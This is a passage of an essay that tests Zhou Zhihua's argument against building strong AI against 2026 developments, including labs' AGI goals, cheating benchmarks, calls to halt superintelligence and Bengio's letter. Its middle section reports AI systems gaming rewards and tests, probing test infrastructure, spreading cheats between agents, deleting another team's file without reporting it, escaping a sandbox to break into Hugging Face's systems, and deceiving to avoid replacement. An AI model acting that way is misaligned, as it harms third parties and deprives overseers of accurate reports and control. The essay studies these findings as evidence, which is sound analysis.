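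Liu's two main reasons are the comparison between aircraft and birds, which Zhou also uses, and the lack of a good test for strong AI. In the best-known candidate, Alan Turing's, a person tries to tell a machine's answers from a human's, but Searle's Chinese room suggests that a machine could pass without understanding anything. Without a good test, researchers cannot tell whether they are making progress. This is a reason to expect slow work on strong AI, but it does not show that nobody could create it unintentionally.

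In 2021 Liu could also point out that AI lacked human-level causal reasoning, common sense and the ability to transfer knowledge between tasks. The gap in practical ability has narrowed since then. In June 2026 Huang told 智东西 that mathematicians at Peking University were making noticeably faster progress with AI, and that it would become normal for AI to solve problems that people pose but cannot solve. Liu could still call all of this weak AI, since he expected tools to act as if they understood, but then no achievement could show that he was wrong.

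Even if Liu is right, a ban would have some effect, because some people pursue strong AI directly. Liu counts research as strong AI if it offers a new and useful clue to how human intelligence arises or how a machine could reproduce it. Most deep learning doesn't meet this definition but much brain science does, so a ban based on it would shut down neuroscience laboratories and leave the largest AI companies mostly alone.

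Zhang Bo doubts that weak AI is obedient. In a 2022 speech quoted in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots' intelligence approached ours, but had "already lost control" of machines that were still rudimentary. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards, so he has some incentive to stress the problem. But he also argues more generally that a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, and so cannot obey completely. If he is right, Zhou's "intelligent tools that obey" will have to give up some intelligence or some obedience, even if they never become conscious.

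## Does the argument fit AI in 2026?

Zhou said in 2017 that scientists mainly study weak AI. Several leading AI companies now say they are trying to build AGI or something beyond it, so his first premise needs to be re-examined.

### What the leading laboratories want

In April 2018, three months after Zhou's essay, OpenAI published a charter saying that it would try to build AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". DeepMind, which Google now owns, had adopted a similar goal in 2010. These ambitions were unusual at the time but no longer are. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), an open letter calling for a ban, says that many leading companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade. Meta has put "superintelligence" in the name of its language-model division, as Asia Business Daily's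 *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* notes.

Chinese companies have similar aims. In September 2025 Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's cloud computing conference that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a starting point. Wu said the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people.

If strong AI is defined by ability, Zhou's premise is false of some of the most important laboratories. It may still be true of most researchers, because many university groups, including Zhou's own, work on narrower problems. But that should not reassure the public much if the laboratories with the most computing power are the exceptions.

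Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020 and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, takes a different approach to AGI. Zhu compares large language models to parrots, which repeat what they hear, and wants machines to be more like crows, which work out how to crack nuts by dropping them in front of cars. In 2024 the institute showed Tong Tong, a virtual child that sets itself tasks according to built-in values, such as fetching a towel when milk spills.

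Zhou's argument depends on a machine having interests of its own, and Zhu is trying to build something like that. Zhu's slogan, 为机器立心, roughly means "giving machines a heart", though 心 can also mean "mind". But the designers choose the values of Zhu's program, Tong Tong, and a program can prefer a clean floor without feeling anything.

None of the companies' goals above mentions consciousness, so judging by stated aims, Zhou's premise still holds in the mind sense. Zeng Yi, who ran the 2021 survey with Sun and now heads a safety institute in Beijing, might dispute that. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, an interview with the newspaper commentator Peng Fei, Zeng called AGI an information-processing tool but superintelligence something close to a living being, with a consciousness of its own. If he is right, a company that aims at superintelligence is aiming at Zhou's strong AI. But consciousness is part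 of how Zeng describes superintelligence, and his description does not show that a machine that outdoes people at every task would have to be conscious.

### Disobedience without a mind

Even simple programs can behave in ways their designers didn't intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The researchers rewarded it for points, assuming that a boat that scored well would also finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

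Researchers call this reward hacking, and language models do it for much the same reason. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that developers score a model's attempts at a task and reinforce what scores well. If cheating scores well, the model learns to cheat. Developers can penalise the cheats a monitor catches, but this may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

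The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for current models in December 2026. The reward-hacking benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other end of the table, cheated in 62.8% of runs. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

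The estimates are rough (the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), and Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Still, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be noise. Differences in training are a much more likely cause than Gemini 3.8 Flash having more of a mind than GPT-6.2 Astra, since GPT-6.2 Astra is the more capable model.

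Cheating is not always disobedience, though. A model that looks up an answer online when nobody has forbidden it has not broken an instruction. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested what happens when someone does forbid it, by giving 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions. The models' propensity to cheat was 33.0% with no rule against it. It fell to 8.5% when the instructions listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Most of the cheating therefore stopped when the rules were clear enough. But eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and the methods shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure. (Four models cheated more after a warning, but with only 23 runs per model under each set of instructions, that could be chance.)

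Agents also pick up cheating from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A bad example in the shared record was enough to change the agents' behaviour, and the change can be explained without supposing that they had gained minds.

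The consequences can be more serious than a false test score. China News Service's *人工智能安全风险凸显* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

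Moody (2026) objects in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that calling such agents "rogue" treats them too much like people. Zhou could agree and say that they are faulty tools for engineers to repair. That description may well be right, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, because a fault in a program that can break into other companies' computers is dangerous whether or not the program has a mind.

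These findings do not settle whether the models have minds, since people also cheat and copy each other's cheating. Asking the models is not much use either, because a model that gives a poor account of what it has just done is not a reliable source on whether it is conscious. Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five models in one set of tests took banned shortcuts, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked afterwards, the models said this was wrong less than half the time.

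Zeng also cites research in which language models facing replacement used deception to protect themselves. These models behaved as though they wanted to survive, although Fu had said on the 2022 panel that computers have no such desire. Perhaps they did so only because they learned from text written by people, who do want to survive. If so, training on human writing could produce the behaviour Zhou fears without the self-consciousness he thinks would cause it.

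The evidence so far shows cheating, break-ins and deception, which are far less serious than a crisis of human survival, but it weakens the link between disobedience and consciousness. If Zhou's rule covers only conscious machines, it permits some dangerous ones. He could extend the rule to any very capable machine that people cannot reliably control, but it would then cover much of what the leading companies are trying to build, and he could no longer reassure the public that the mainstream is doing something else.

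Zhou regards a self-aware machine as the danger, but Zeng thinks some self-awareness may be part of the solution. At a Beijing forum in July 2026, Zeng said that models reflect the statistics of internet text and have not formed human values for themselves, according to China News Service. His group has catalogued 176 patterns of bad human behaviour and has so far seen fewer than 30 of them in language models. He wants developers to give models self-perception, the ability to take another's perspective and an experience of empathy, so that they form their own moral judgments. A machine that understood people's suffering might be kinder, but it would also better understand how to manipulate them.

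### Zhou since 2023

Zhou's recent public remarks are about topics other than strong AI. In August 2026 he told Gan Xiao that industry has a somewhat superstitious faith in large models. He argued that no single algorithm suits every job, and that using a large model where a small one would do wastes computing power and can give worse results. His team is working on ways to combine many models without revealing their training data, and on making models more trustworthy.

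This is consistent with his earlier preference for tools, although the reasons he gives are practical. Zhou did not mention strong AI, AGI or human survival, and no later statement by him on those subjects has turned up. That is weak evidence that he changed his mind, or even that he has been silent, because he may have discussed them in lectures or in Chinese publications that are hard to search.

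Zhou told Gan that his group decided around 2012 that the principles and methods for training models on large amounts of data in a fixed environment were basically mature, and that what remained was large-scale engineering. Companies have since done much of that engineering, and the results include agents that can break out of a test environment. Researchers may therefore get close to strong AI, in the ability sense, by scaling up methods they had long regarded as ordinary.

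### Who should abstain, and from what?

The Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 and soon reported almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Asia Business Daily names two Chinese signatories, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu. Both are now at Tsinghua University. It is not clear whether Zhou signed, because the coverage does not name him but names only a handful of people.

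Its drafters, like Zhou, contrast useful AI tools with something more dangerous, but they define the dangerous kind by its ability, not by whether it is conscious. Their ban would therefore cover a mindless program that outperformed everyone at nearly everything but not a conscious program with the intelligence of a mouse, while Zhou's rule would do the opposite.

The ban would also end once its conditions are met. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist who supported the statement, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. Russell's description seems to conflict with the word "prohibition", but it is fair if developers could meet the conditions. If nobody can show that a superintelligence is controllable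 before building one, the ban is permanent in practice.

Like Zhou, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, has appealed to individuals. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) addressed researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He said he was not judging those who stay, and acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

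| Appeal | Who should abstain | From what | For how long | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Researchers who expect to succeed | Work on strong AI | No limit given | Conscience |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All developers | Developing superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | Presumably law, though the statement names no enforcer |
| Bengio | Safety-minded staff | Working for frontier companies | No limit given | Conscience |

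Bengio is asking people to leave their employers, but not the field. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, is trying to build advanced AI that will not scheme and will respect human safety instructions. Zhou would probably call such an AI a tool. The letter is also partly a recruitment notice, since Bengio writes that LawZero lacks time and people like his readers.

If they follow his advice, the companies would lose the employees most likely to notice a problem and object to it. Whether leaving does more good than staying depends on what those employees can achieve inside. Someone who can stop an unsafe release should probably stay, while someone whose work mainly makes a risky model easier to sell has a better reason to leave. Bengio assumes the second case is more common, and he may be right, but he gives no figures.

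Bengio's letter also contains evidence that Zhou's warning may not deter the people it was meant for. The warning, as Tse quotes it, was for researchers who really believe their efforts will produce results. Bengio admits that he used to tell himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find the fixes in time. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, on the "almost resignation" of colleagues who accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can, even if they think there is a decent chance that it all spirals out of control. These colleagues stay even though they believe that the technology will work and may be disastrous.

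Besides relying on conscience, Bengio wants treaties and institutions, with guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the two joined 400 scientists in October in calling for an international regulator. But Bengio doubts that sufficient regulation will come in time, and he recalls that a 1946 American plan to put atomic weapons under international control collapsed within a year.

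An inspector could test what a machine can do and count the chips used to train it. Nobody has a comparable test for self-consciousness, so a government that wanted to enforce Zhou's rule would probably have to base it on ability instead.

### Chinese institutions and frontier risk

Chinese institutions now take a much larger part in work on the risks of the most capable AI than Ding found in 2018. In February 2025, a group including Tsinghua University and BAAI launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Yao and Zhang Yaqin helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together. At its London meeting in April 2026, participants warned that groups with limited technical skill might acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua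 AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that their declaration also mentions losing control of increasingly autonomous systems.

Some Chinese researchers describe the danger as starkly as Zhou did. According to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026 that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, and that people must not forget their responsibility to control it. But the usual conclusion is that people should manage the risk while development continues. At the forum later that month where Zeng proposed his remedy, several scholars said absolute safety was hard to achieve and the aim should be to reduce risk as far as possible.

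Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University, went further in October. In *对话龚克*, an interview for the magazine Caixin, Xu Luyi (2026) reports Gong's view that not developing AI is the greatest insecurity of all. Gong wants flexible regulation and engineers who build ethical rules into their designs, rather than a halt to development until safety is certain. This does not necessarily contradict Zhou, because Gong was speaking of AI in general and Zhou has never proposed to stop developing AI tools. They disagree only if Gong would also build a machine that might refuse to be used as a tool.
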